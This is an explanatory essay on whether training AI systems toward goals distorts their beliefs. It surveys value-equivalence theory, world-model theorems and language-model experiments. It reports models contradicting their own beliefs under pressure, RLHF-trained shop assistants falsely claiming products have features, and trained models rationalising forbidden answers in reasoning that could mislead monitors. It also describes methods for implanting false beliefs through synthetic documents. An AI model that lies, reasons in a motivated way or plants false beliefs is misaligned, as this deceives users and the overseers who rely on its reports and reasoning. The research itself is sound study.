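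Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), describes the same imbalance. He thinks many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately but leave the system's goal a "free parameter". He imagines a team that trains an AI not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and to let its operators shut it down. When the system becomes much more capable, he expects the training against wishful thinking to hold and the training about shutdown to fail.

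If this is right, systems trained on different goals should come to agree about the world while still wanting different things. If someone replaced a system's goal, its old beliefs should still suit the new goal. Not everyone accepts the comparison between beliefs and goals. A later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, also sets out the opposite case, that good goals generalise further than capabilities. It suggests that the two sides disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI.

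There is a separate reason to doubt the claim about beliefs. The grower learned about her soil because her crop depended on it, but she could be wrong about the soil on Mars all her life without any effect on her crop. Training likewise corrects only errors that affect what the developer measures. If the developer measures success at a single goal, many errors may go uncorrected.

### Models that are right only where it matters

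In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn reward. Some of these programs learn a model of their environment and use it to plan. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argued that how accurate such a model has to be depends on what the program will use it for.

A program plans by estimating the value of each state, meaning the total reward it can expect from there onwards. To evaluate a policy π, it repeatedly applies a rule called the Bellman operator to a function *v* that assigns a value to every state:

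T_π[*v*](s) = E[r(s, A) + γ*v*(S′)].

Here A is the action the policy picks in state s, r is the immediate reward, S′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The model supplies the probabilities of the possible next states. Grimm and colleagues call two models value equivalent, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if this rule gives the same results under both models for every policy and function in those sets.

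Suppose a robot delivers post in a building with a faulty lift. Whichever button the robot presses, the lift goes to the ground floor 50% of the time, the first floor 30% of the time and the roof 20% of the time. For delivering post, the ground floor is worth 10, the first floor 4 and the roof 0. For watering plants, the first floor is worth 10 and the other floors 0. Rewards are not discounted. The table compares the true model with a false one.

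| | Ground floor | First floor | Roof | Value for post | Value for plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 3 |
| False model | 0.62 | 0 | 0.38 | 6.2 | 0 |

If the robot only delivers post, the false model is as good as the true one. If taking the stairs is worth 5 for post, the robot will correctly take the lift under either model. This goes further than Hoffman's games, where players tuned to payoffs needn't have believed anything false, because the robot's model falsely implies that the lift never stops at the first floor.

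The robot does lose something when its goal changes. If the stairs are worth 2 for watering plants, the robot should still take the lift, which is worth 3. But the false model gives the lift a value of 0, so the robot will take the stairs.

A robot that has to be right about both values can't use the false model, because only the true probabilities give 6.2 for post and 3 for plants. Grimm and colleagues prove that, in general, adding policies or functions can shrink the set of adequate models but never enlarge it, and that if the set contains the true model at the start, it always will.

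They also work out how fast the set shrinks. With |S| states, |A| actions, *m* policies and *k* functions, the set of adequate models has at most

|S|(|S||A| − *mk*)

dimensions, provided that none of the policies or functions is redundant. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the probabilities start with 1,900 dimensions of freedom. Five suitable policies and ten functions reduce this to at most 1,000, and five policies and twenty functions reduce it to zero. Only the true model is then left. So the policies must between them try every action in every state, and there must be as many independent functions as there are states. (The robot needed only two functions for three floors because probabilities have to add up to 1, which provides the third constraint.)

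A function is redundant if it is a combination of others. Suppose the robot gets a third job in which the ground floor is worth 10 and the first floor 14. These are the sums of the values for post and plants, so a model that is right about both of those jobs will also give the right value for the new one, 9.2. An agent can therefore be ready for a goal it has never had if that goal is a combination of old ones. By the same reasoning, a thousand variations on delivering post may do nothing to correct the robot's beliefs. This fits Berke's finding that accuracy evolved more easily when payoffs overlapped less.

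An agent with limited memory may even do worse at its present goal if it tries to be accurate about everything. Grimm and colleagues prove that when an agent can choose only from a restricted set of models, the one that best predicts what happens next may give the wrong values, even if another model in the set gives exactly the right ones. The post robot, for example, might use up its memory on predicting how the building's pigeons behave and have none left for what affects its deliveries.

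### Every way of pursuing one goal

Grimm's condition for identifying the true model is very demanding, because it covers functions that don't represent the value of anything the program could do. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) weakened it by requiring a model to be right only about actual value functions, which give the total reward from following some policy in the real environment.

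Under this weaker condition, many false models usually remain adequate even if the program has to evaluate every possible policy. Any of them is good enough for planning, because the policy it ranks best is also the best in reality. Grimm and colleagues give an example in which each state has two parts, *x* and *y*, and the value depends only on *x*. The model can then be wrong about *y* in any way. In a video game, *y* might be the background scenery.

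All these value functions belong to a single reward, so the result concerns a program that tries everything to achieve one goal. Such a program may not learn what it would need for other goals. For example, a robot could try every possible way of delivering post without needing accurate beliefs about the lights in the lift. If someone then asked it to replace the bulbs before they failed, it would have to learn about them from scratch.

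Researchers designing single-purpose programs may see an advantage in ignoring details irrelevant to the program's goal, because the program then has less to learn. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this approach as deliberate misspecification, in which the model estimates value correctly even where it incorrectly predicts what the program will observe.

### MuZero and unfamiliar policies

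MuZero, a DeepMind program, plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level and has learned many Atari games. It turns the current position into an internal summary, then predicts how each action would change the summary and what reward would follow. Its designers trained it to predict rewards, values and its own choice of moves, but never how the next position would look. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, this kind of training reduces an upper limit on how far the model falls short of proper value equivalence.

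In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how accurate MuZero's learned model is. They trained 30 copies of MuZero to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They compared the reward a sequence of actions would actually earn with the reward the model predicted. In general, the model wasn't accurate enough to evaluate policies, and it became less accurate the more a policy differed from the one MuZero had used to collect its data.

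MuZero plays well anyway, partly because when it plans, it simulates various sequences of moves but focuses more on moves it already tends to make, which are the ones its model is most accurate about. An earlier study that He and colleagues discuss found that, in most domains, planning during play added little to the trained program's performance.

These experiments changed the policy but not the goal. A new goal usually requires new behaviour, so a program like MuZero would probably have to rely on its model where the model is least accurate. It would also have to relearn the rewards. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) notes that earlier work found MuZero's generalisation imperfect, even though MuZero has several features that researchers expect to help, including planning and the reuse of past experience.

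### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Value equivalence is a condition on models, so it doesn't settle whether an agent needs one. *General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind, shows that an agent must have a model if it is good enough at a wide enough range of goals. Such agents therefore can't do without a model in the way the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991, when he argued that intelligent behaviour can come from simple loops of perception and action because the world is its own best model.

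The theorem applies to an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can see which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other, and the probability of each outcome of an action in a given state never changes. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action there, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal of depth up to *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, for example, it must succeed at least 45% of the time at a goal that a perfect agent would achieve half the time.

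The proof consists of a method for reading the probabilities off the agent's choices. Suppose we want to know how likely the robot's lift is to stop at the first floor, and we can't look inside the robot. We give it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- ring its bell, then take ten rides and reach the first floor at most *k* times
- flash its light, then take ten rides and reach the first floor more than *k* times.

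If the robot rings its bell, it has chosen the "at most" half. We repeat this with *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The true probability of reaching the first floor on a ride is 0.3, so the chance of reaching it at most twice in ten rides is 0.38, and at most three times is 0.65. A perfect robot will flash its light when *k* is 0, 1 or 2 and ring its bell when *k* is 3 or more. Dividing 3 by the ten rides gives 0.3, the true probability.

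We can infer the probability less exactly from a robot that often fails. If δ is 0.5, the robot may choose either option as long as its chance of success is at least half that of the other. It could then switch at 2, 3 or 4, so we could infer only that the probability is roughly 0.2 to 0.4. More rides would narrow this range, because the share of rides on which the lift stops at the first floor is usually closer to 30% when there are more rides.

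Each ride adds two steps to the goal, one for getting back to the lift and one for the outcome, and the bell or light adds one more. Ten rides therefore make a goal of depth 21. Richens and colleagues prove that, if *P* is the true probability of an outcome, the estimate will be wrong by at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

The table gives some examples.

| True probability *P* | Failure rate δ | Goal depth *n* | Largest possible error |
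|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.745 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 501 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 451 | 0.105 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.021 |

At a depth of 2 the limit is useless, since no estimate of a probability of 0.5 could be wrong by more than 0.5. By a depth of 501, the probability can be estimated from the agent's choices to within about three percentage points. The row with a failure rate of 0.9 describes an agent that may succeed only a tenth as often as a perfect one. Its choices at a depth of 451 give as accurate an estimate as the more reliable agent's choices at a depth of 51. An agent that achieves very long goals even occasionally must therefore have learned a lot about its environment.

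Rare events are the main exception. When the true probability is 0.01, the permitted error at a depth of 51 is 0.021, more than twice the probability. An agent could therefore meet the standard while acting as if the event never happens. This error might do no harm while the robot delivers post. But if the event is the lift's cable snapping, and someone later gives the robot the goal of keeping passengers safe, the difference between 1% and zero will matter a great deal.

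To estimate a probability, Richens and colleagues need the agent to be good at only a small family of either-or goals, like the one about the ten rides. They point out that the resulting model could, in principle, be used to plan for any well-defined goal. So an agent trained on some goals can end up with the information it would need for goals its developers never considered.

### An experiment with twenty states

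Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in simulation. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on records of random wandering through this environment, between 500 and 10,000 steps long, with ten agents for each length.

The estimates improved as the agents gained experience. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 after 500 steps of experience to 0.034 after 10,000. Deeper goals also reduced the error, but with diminishing returns. For the most experienced agents, it was 0.066 at a depth of 10 and 0.031 at a depth of 600, presumably because most of the remaining error came from what the agents had not learned.

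Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't strictly apply to any of them. The method still worked, which suggests that an agent only needs to be good at long goals on average. However, Richens and colleagues had built the agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment confirms that one can recover a model from an agent's choices, but it can't show that an agent built without a model would develop one.

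### Goals that end after one step

Having many goals isn't enough to require an accurate model if every goal concerns only what happens straight after the agent's first action. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at every such goal, and we may still learn nothing about any of the probabilities from its choices.

Suppose the robot can choose between two lifts with the same fault. Whichever floor or set of floors it wants the next ride to end on, it does equally well in either lift. So it can always choose perfectly even if it has no idea how often the lifts go to each floor.

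In the earlier example, two immediate goals were enough to fix the probabilities because value equivalence requires the robot's model to produce the correct number for each goal, such as 6.2 for post. But to act well, the robot only has to pick the better option, and any number above 5 would make it prefer the lift to the stairs. Longer goals make the numbers matter more, because the robot has to weigh one uncertain plan against another.

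### Agents whose single goal is replaced

The theorem assumes competence at many goals, so it doesn't guarantee that an agent will have an accurate model if developers train it on one goal and then give it another. If the robot has only delivered post, it may wrongly believe that the lift never stops at the first floor, and the theorem doesn't imply that it will correct this belief when its job changes to watering plants. If it later becomes good at many long tasks, it must have learned the truth by then, but it may also remain bad at them.

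An unforeseen change of goals should be less of a problem for an agent that already has many goals. A robot that has carried post, watered plants and moved furniture over several floors will probably know enough about the lift to take on a job nobody had planned for. This is the theorem's strongest support for the idea that accurate belief stays useful when goals change, but it depends on the agent having had varied goals before the change.

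The agent may still be unable to use its model for the new goal. Richens and colleagues use "contain" to mean only that an outsider could work out the probabilities from the agent's behaviour. They don't claim that the agent plans with the model, and they say nothing about what it knows. A baker's choices might reveal precisely how damp air affects flour, even if she couldn't use that information to store flour for someone else.

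This is still more than some earlier results established. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem that people often cite as showing that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that, under what the theorem actually shows, a controller that does the same thing in every state could count as a model.

An agent's behaviour can also reveal its beliefs, even when they are false. If an agent does well by the standards of its own model, the method of Richens and colleagues recovers that model, including any mistakes. If the robot were sure that the lift reached the first floor half the time, it would switch from its light to its bell at 5 instead of 3. Competence in the real environment rules out such mistakes, so we can be only as confident that the model is accurate as we are that the agent succeeds in that environment.

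The theorem's assumptions also leave out some of the situations in which the grower found accuracy hard to maintain. The theorem assumes that probabilities never change, so an agent that has learned them once doesn't need to check them again, but cider prices do change. It also assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about its current state, whereas the grower can't see canker under the bark. Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what an agent would have to learn about things it can't observe.

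They compare a change of goals with a change in the environment. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that an agent that adapts to enough changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. Adapting to new goals alone requires less causal knowledge. Suppose a barometer and the weather always change together. An agent can pursue goals about either of them if it knows how both respond to its actions. But if someone replaces the barometer with one that sticks, the agent will also need to know that the weather moves the needle, not the other way round.

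### Predicting orbits without gravity

Yudkowsky's argument is about prediction, which might correct beliefs more thoroughly than the pursuit of reward does, because a system that has to predict everything it observes can't ignore details that don't affect reward. But such a system may still learn less than we would expect.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It became very good at predicting a planet's next position. They then trained it a little further to predict the force acting on each planet. A model that relied on something like Newton's law of gravity should have been able to do this easily. But the formula that best fitted its answers was not Newton's law, and it differed from one sample of data to another.

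They found something similar with the board game Othello. A network trained to predict legal moves tended to confuse positions that allowed the same next moves. We would expect this from value equivalence, since the network didn't need to tell those positions apart. *General agents contain world models* mentions a more favourable result from 2022, when Kenneth Li and colleagues reported that they could read the state of an Othello board from the internal activity of a network trained on the game. The two results are compatible if the network represents much of the board but doesn't rely on all of it when it learns a new task.

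The orbit experiment doesn't contradict the theorem either. In Richens's sense, a world model only has to give the probability of each next state, and the transformer did this well for planetary positions. Kepler likewise described the orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them. Yudkowsky could reply that a more capable system, or one that had to predict falling apples and tides as well as planets, would have found the law of gravity because it explains them all. That is plausible, but it would mean that the correction comes from the range of things a system has to predict, not just from its accuracy about some of them.

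Language models have to predict a wide range of things. Zhu points out that their training text is full of events, actions and their consequences. Predicting the next word can therefore give a model practice at inferring what an action will lead to, what someone will do next, and what they must have done already. He suggests that such a model may acquire an implicit picture of the world without anyone designing it to.

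But a language model at this stage of its training is corrected by text, and people write things that are false. Yudkowsky makes a related point about systems that learn from human ratings. People make systematic mistakes when they rate answers, so the system that best predicts their ratings will have learned to predict the mistakes too. Similarly, a language model that predicts the words "moles eat roots" in an old gardening manual may be predicting the manual correctly, even though moles eat worms.

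## Whether training language models toward a goal bends what they believe

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further towards some goal, such as pleasing the people who rate its answers. Suppose a model then starts telling gardeners that a useless mole repellent works. It might still believe the repellent is useless but have learned not to say so. It might favour the product and talk itself into recommending it. Or it might have come to believe that the repellent works. To tell these possibilities apart, we need a measure of the model's beliefs that doesn't depend on what it tells gardeners.

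Rewarding a model for something doesn't guarantee that the model will pursue it for its own sake. The experiments below therefore concern trained tendencies that work like goals but may not be final goals.

### What could count as a model's belief

The simplest way to find out what a model believes is to ask it when it has no reason to mislead. The MASK benchmark does this by asking neutral questions repeatedly, and Ren and colleagues found that larger models more often give consistent answers. The method works on any model, even if the developer keeps its inner workings secret. But consistency shows only that a model has a settled way of answering, which it could also have if it were always playing a role.

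Multiple-choice questions can also reveal a degree of confidence. Before a model produces a word, it assigns a probability to every word it might produce, so researchers can compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and treat the result as a credence. We could score that credence with the quadratic rule, as we would the grower's credence in frost. But the probability that a model says "yes" need not match how likely it takes the claim to be. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also note in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* that a model's stated confidence and its answer probabilities can give different numbers.

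People's actions often reveal their beliefs better than their words, and Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to models in *Believe It or Not*. They taught a model that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then gave it tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. A model that had only memorised a sentence about cakes would have little reason to change its maintenance estimate. However, a model can also act on a falsehood because its instructions tell it to. When the researchers put false facts into models' instructions, the models used them in tasks like these but often gave them up when challenged.

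Researchers can also train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell whether a statement is true from the model's activations, the thousands of numbers it computes as it reads the statement. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on 200 general-knowledge questions, then applied them to the false facts. The probes classified most of the false facts in the instructions as true, even though the models gave them up easily. Stricter probes, trained to catch falsehoods of this kind, detected most of them. This doesn't prove that the models disbelieved them, because some of the falsehoods came from documents the researchers had written for training. The probes may have reacted to a quirk of those documents, which used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages.

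All these measures can mislead, but in different ways, so a model is much more likely to believe a falsehood that it repeats, acts on, defends and represents like a truth than one that passes only a single test.

### When only the statement changes

MASK contains 1,500 examples that give a model a reason to say something false but no reason to believe it. Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that claim to report new evidence, because a model might reasonably revise its beliefs after reading them. The prompts call for text that could mislead an audience, such as a grant proposal or a press statement.

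Grok 2 contradicted its own belief in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may not describe current ones. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automated verdicts 86.4% of the time. After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, they also asked it to step out of its role and say whether it had told the truth. Its answer matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of the cases where the benchmark had recorded a clear lie or a clearly honest answer. Models that showed a stronger preference for honest actions in a separate test also lied less often.

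A model can say one thing and believe another, but Ren and colleagues measure belief only when the model isn't under pressure. A model that sincerely believed its statement only while under pressure would get the same result as one that lied. The pressure also comes from the prompt, so MASK can't show what happens to a belief when training changes the goal.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a change that did come from training. They compared two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people rate highly. Here the training rewarded the immediate satisfaction of customers in an imaginary shop. In each of 3,600 scenarios, a customer wanted some feature, such as 5G in a phone. Depending on the scenario, the assistant could see that the cheapest item had the feature, could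 see that it lacked the feature, or had no information either way. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b told the customer that the item had the feature.

| What the assistant could see | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The item has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The item lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To find out whether the model's belief had changed too, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions about the same items and used the answer probabilities as its beliefs. They then calculated what they call the Bullshit Index, after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to the truth. The index is

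1 − |*r*|,

where *r* is the correlation between how strongly the model believes each statement and whether it claims that the statement is true.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to each of two statements and 0.1 to each of two others. If it asserts the two it believes and denies the rest, *r* is 1 and the index is 0. If it asserts one statement from each pair and denies the other, *r* is 0 and the index is 1. A perfect liar, who asserts what he disbelieves and denies what he believes, also scores 0, because his claims depend entirely on his beliefs. The index also doesn't detect statements that are true but misleading, such as praise for a fund's past returns that leaves out the risks. Such statements also became much more common after training.

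Training raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues say that the models appear to have become less committed to reporting the truth, not more confused about it. This is plausible, but the index alone can't establish it, because it compares claims with beliefs, not beliefs with facts. The index might have risen just as much if the assistant's beliefs had also become less accurate. The assistant could also easily stay right about most of these items because it had their descriptions in front of it, so the experiment can't show whether training would change a belief that a model has to remember.

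We have good reason to expect the belief to survive in a case like this, because the shop assistant's reward depends only on what it says. The novelist had to fool herself because her pleasure came from what she expected. Training could raise the assistant's reward by changing only its claims, and changing its beliefs too would add nothing unless believing those claims made it more convincing.

### When the reasoning bends

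Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to do this while rewarding it for favouring one kind of answer. Two versions learned opposite preferences between a smaller payoff now and a larger one later, two learned opposite preferences between safe and risky options, and a fifth learned to comply with harmful requests. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every training question, and the researchers trained it to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest.

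They then gave the models new questions, along with written principles that required the opposite of what the training had rewarded. For example, a model that had learned to prefer immediate payoffs was told to choose whatever had the greatest long-term benefit. As training went on, the models followed the principles less and increasingly argued that the principles supported the forbidden answer. One model chose the immediate payoff, misread a principle about being helpful, and played down another about creating value, remarking, "I may not even need it in a year".

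Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), looking for signs such as logical jumps and vague statements. To check these scores, one researcher rated 50 responses from the eighth round of one version on the same scale. The two ratings were identical for 27 responses and within a point for 46. The average score rose during training in all five versions.

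Motivated reasoning also appeared in both directions. The model that had learned caution produced reasons for caution when its principles called for risk, and the model that had learned to take risks did the reverse, so a general preference for caution can't explain the result. The researchers also hadn't rewarded the models for explaining principles away, since the principles appeared only in the test. This reasoning can also mislead people or programs that read it to monitor a model.

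Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once, on a single small model. In the main test, they also asked most of the models for their own answer before having them work through the principles, which may have led the models to defend the answer they had just given. When the researchers instead told the models simply to follow the principles, the models complied more often. Motivated reasoning still usually increased, but less smoothly.

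It isn't clear whether any of the models' beliefs about the world changed. The models mostly misrepresented what their principles required, and a belief about that is not a belief about payoffs or risks. The model that wrote that it might not need the money in a year may have misjudged its imagined future needs, or it may only have been producing text before an answer it was going to give anyway. Howe and Carroll point out that a model could sincerely accept its own distorted reasoning. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same model for predictions when it had nothing to justify.

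### Motives from prompts and characters

In people, a sentence or two can be enough to prompt motivated reasoning. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four political studies with ten language models. In one of the original studies, people read about a 2007 American energy law. Those who expected to have to justify their party affiliation afterwards moved towards their party's position. Expecting to have to justify their opinion of the law made no difference to what others thought.

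The models didn't follow the human pattern. For each study, Pate and colleagues ranked the conditions by average opinion and compared each model's ranking with the human one, using a correlation that is 1 if the orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated. The highest correlation was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini in the energy study, but the same model scored −0.26 in a study of oil drilling and immigration. Seven of the ten models declined to answer so often that the researchers left them out of at least one study.

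The models' support for a policy was also less closely correlated with the strength of the case for it than people's support was. In the two studies that asked how strong the arguments were, the correlation was 0.79 and 0.90 for people and ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 for the models. A weak correlation might indicate motivated reasoning, but it might also mean that a model is bad at weighing arguments.

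These results don't show that language models are free of motivated reasoning. Comparing a model with human averages can show whether the same things sway both, but a model might have different motives. Asking someone to justify her party affiliation gives her a motive because she has a party, but Pate and colleagues mostly tested models without assigning them one. Howe and Carroll, by contrast, trained a preference into their model over ten rounds before testing it.

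Assigning a character to a model might give it the motive it lacks. Pate and colleagues mention earlier studies in which models assigned a political affiliation, gender or occupation behaved in ways that resembled motivated reasoning. But when they gave demographic profiles to some models in one of the four studies, the results still didn't match those of people. Even a close match would be hard to interpret, because a model that answers in character may only be predicting what such a person would say.

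Training a character into a model can also change its answers on matters the training didn't cover. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained copies of ten models, each on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The reactions for each copy came from one underlying belief, for example that the speaker is incapable, but hardly ever named it. When the researchers asked about other matters, such as how the speaker would cope with a problem or explain an event, the models chose the replies that fitted the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. The effect remained when the researchers gave the model another role.

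Copies that learned from the "incapable" reactions were also about three to six times as likely as those that learned the opposite to reply "I don't know" to factual questions they could answer correctly. A researcher who asked neutral questions and took "I don't know" at face value would wrongly conclude that training had erased the facts. If training made anything less accurate, it was the model's beliefs about its own abilities. Wu and colleagues trained on a character's reactions and not towards a goal, but developers often use similar first-person data to make assistants warm or engaging.

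### When the belief itself moves

Researchers can change what a model treats as true. To implant a false fact, Slocum and colleagues had a language model write tens of thousands of documents, including news articles and textbook passages, as if the fact were true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They did this for 24 false facts, from believable ones about recent news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

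Most of these beliefs held up well under pressure. When the researchers told the model it had just been trained on something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles, it gave the false answer only slightly less often. They also had another model point out contradictions over four turns of debate, and the trained model often argued back, citing details from the invented documents. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, giving the model more time to think made almost no difference. It sometimes recalled that 350°F was the usual advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F.

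Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were less secure. The model that had learned the wrong law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but it could pick out the error when the researchers showed it a text stating that law and asked what was false. But some of the most plausible falsehoods passed every test, and even the stricter probes couldn't distinguish them from things the model had learned normally.

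These experiments show that further training can change a model's belief, but they don't show that a goal can change it. The researchers gave the model no goal that favored believing cakes should bake at 450°F. It changed its answer because they deceived it with thousands of documents that agreed on that temperature, and such agreement is often good evidence. Its belief may even be honest in the sense used here, like that of the carter who trusted a misleading note in his own handwriting.

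Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any false fact they placed in a marked part of its instructions. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about invented facts, putting the relevant fact before each document. They then gave it new falsehoods and counted how often it acted on them without mentioning where they came from. On simple questions, the original model did so 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. But when a user pushed back, the trained model gave up these falsehoods more readily than models trained on one fact each.

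Having many goals does little to keep an agent's beliefs accurate if those beliefs can change to suit each goal. Sutradhar and Roger's model comes fairly close to this, since one sentence in its instructions can change what it treats as true. If ordinary prompts have a weaker form of this effect, a model might believe one thing when selling and another when buying, and doing one task would not correct the belief it holds during the other.

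The researchers also rewarded the model for acting on a fact without naming its source, which further raised the measured rate of belief. They warn that this makes the measure harder to trust, because the model may have learned to pass the test without believing anything new. As a check, they used a tool that translates activations into words and counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" came up. These words were common when the original model processed a false fact and rare in the trained models. That suggests the trained models weren't internally rejecting the facts, though a model could presumably reject a claim without any of those words coming up.

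### Truthful feedback that spoils a forecast

Training can also make beliefs less accurate by accident. Shi and colleagues started with a small language model that had learned to predict what would happen when a robot arm pushed a cube past another object. On layouts it hadn't seen, its estimates of the chance of a mishap were wrong by 2.4 percentage points on average. They then trained it further on comparisons. A judge with access to the real outcome of a push picked the closer of two possible outcomes, and the training raised that outcome's probability relative to the other's. Developers often use this method, known as Bradley-Terry, to train models on human preferences.

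Truthful comparisons can produce a wrong forecast. Suppose, as an invented example, that the cube ends up on the left half the time, on the right half the time, and never in the middle. When the judge compares "middle" with "left", "left" wins if the cube went left, and "middle" wins if it went right, because "middle" is closer. So "middle" wins half of these comparisons, and likewise half of those against "right". "Left" and "right" also each win half of their comparisons with each other. The method therefore gives each outcome a probability of one third, although the cube never ends up in the middle.

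In the robot experiment, the Bradley-Terry training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that never occurred in any of the 80 simulated variations of a push. When the researchers trained the model on the same comparisons with a method that accounted for the judge's rule, the figure was at most 1.4 points, so the comparisons contained enough information to keep the forecasts accurate. A robot that kept its old safety threshold after the Bradley-Terry training would have refused pushes that were safe.

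These errors were not motivated. The researchers trained the model's forecasts directly instead of giving it a goal that the forecasts might serve, and the only benefit of expecting impossible outcomes was a better score on the comparisons. The researchers also used only one small model and one simulated task. But training on human preferences could damage a goal-directed model's forecasts in the same way, and an observer might mistake the damage for wishful thinking.

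### A test that would settle the matter

A brief search found no study that changes a model's goal, keeps its evidence fixed and measures its predictions about facts it must recall, though one may exist. Liang and colleagues changed the goal and measured belief, but the relevant facts were usually in the prompt. Howe and Carroll gave models opposite preferences but examined the models' reasoning, not their forecasts. A study that combined the two approaches could distinguish a change in what a model says from a change in what it believes.

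Suppose researchers invent a valley and write ten years of frost records for it, so that nothing in a language model's earlier training is relevant. They train the model until it forecasts frost there accurately, then make several copies. They reward one copy whenever a grower buys heaters, another whenever a grower decides against them, and a third for something unrelated, such as short answers. They give the copies no new records.

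The researchers would have to make sure that the reward wasn't itself evidence about frost. If recommending heaters always earned reward, a model could reasonably infer that frost was more common than it had thought. The training prompts should therefore explain that the reward is a sales commission, unrelated to the weather. As a control, another copy of the model could read the same sales talk as a record of someone else's work. This matters because Wu and colleagues found that reactions presented as another person's thoughts still had much of their effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, they shifted choices by 16.5 percentage points, compared with 22 when the model produced them as its own.

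After training, each copy would advise customers and make private forecasts. It would make some forecasts right after thinking about a sale, and others in answer to neutral questions or as bets that rewarded accuracy. The table shows how the heater-selling copy and its opposite would compare under each explanation.

| | Advice to customers | Forecasts after thinking about a sale | Neutral forecasts and bets |
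|---|---|---|---|
| Only the statement changes | Different | Same | Same |
| The reasoning bends | Different | Different | Same |
| The belief itself moves | Different | Different | Different |

Suppose the records support a credence of 0.7 in frost on a certain night, but in neutral conditions the heater seller gives 0.85 and its opposite gives 0.55. Under the quadratic score, each has an expected penalty 0.15² = 0.0225 higher than it would have at 0.7. The direction of the errors is more informative than their size, because if training had only damaged the model's memory, its errors would not be expected to favour whatever earned the commission. Researchers could use the copy that learned to give short answers to estimate how much damage to expect from training alone. They should also repeat the experiment with several models and several training runs, and never reward a copy for its answers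 to the neutral questions.

They could then swap the goals without adding any records. The heater seller would now be rewarded for talking growers out of heaters. If its neutral forecast fell from 0.85 to 0.55, its belief would be following its current goal. If the forecast stayed at 0.85, the error from the old goal would have persisted. Other copies could use the same records to pursue many goals from the start, such as selling heaters, insuring crops and booking pickers. Exaggerating the risk of frost would help these copies sell heaters but would also lead them to book too few pickers, so their forecasts should stay closer to 0.7 if competence at many goals requires an accurate model, as the theorem about general agents suggests.

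## Whether it helps to value truth for its own sake

An agent that cares about accuracy only because it helps with a crop or a commission may stop caring when its goal changes. It might be more reliable if it wanted truth as a final goal, or if it followed the evidence out of habit, without working out each time whether this was worthwhile. The grower who still writes down the temperature every evening has such a habit, while her cousin, who has never grown anything and reads old weather records for pleasure, wants truth for its own sake.

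### Truth as one goal among others

An agent that values truth for its own sake can stay accurate while its other goals change. The cousin would keep reading about the weather if she took up beekeeping and then the violin, because her interest in it never depended on either. But pursuing truth takes time from an agent's other goals, and the agent may learn about the wrong subjects. If the cousin loves rainfall tables and finds soil dull, her curiosity will be of little use when she inherits the meadow.

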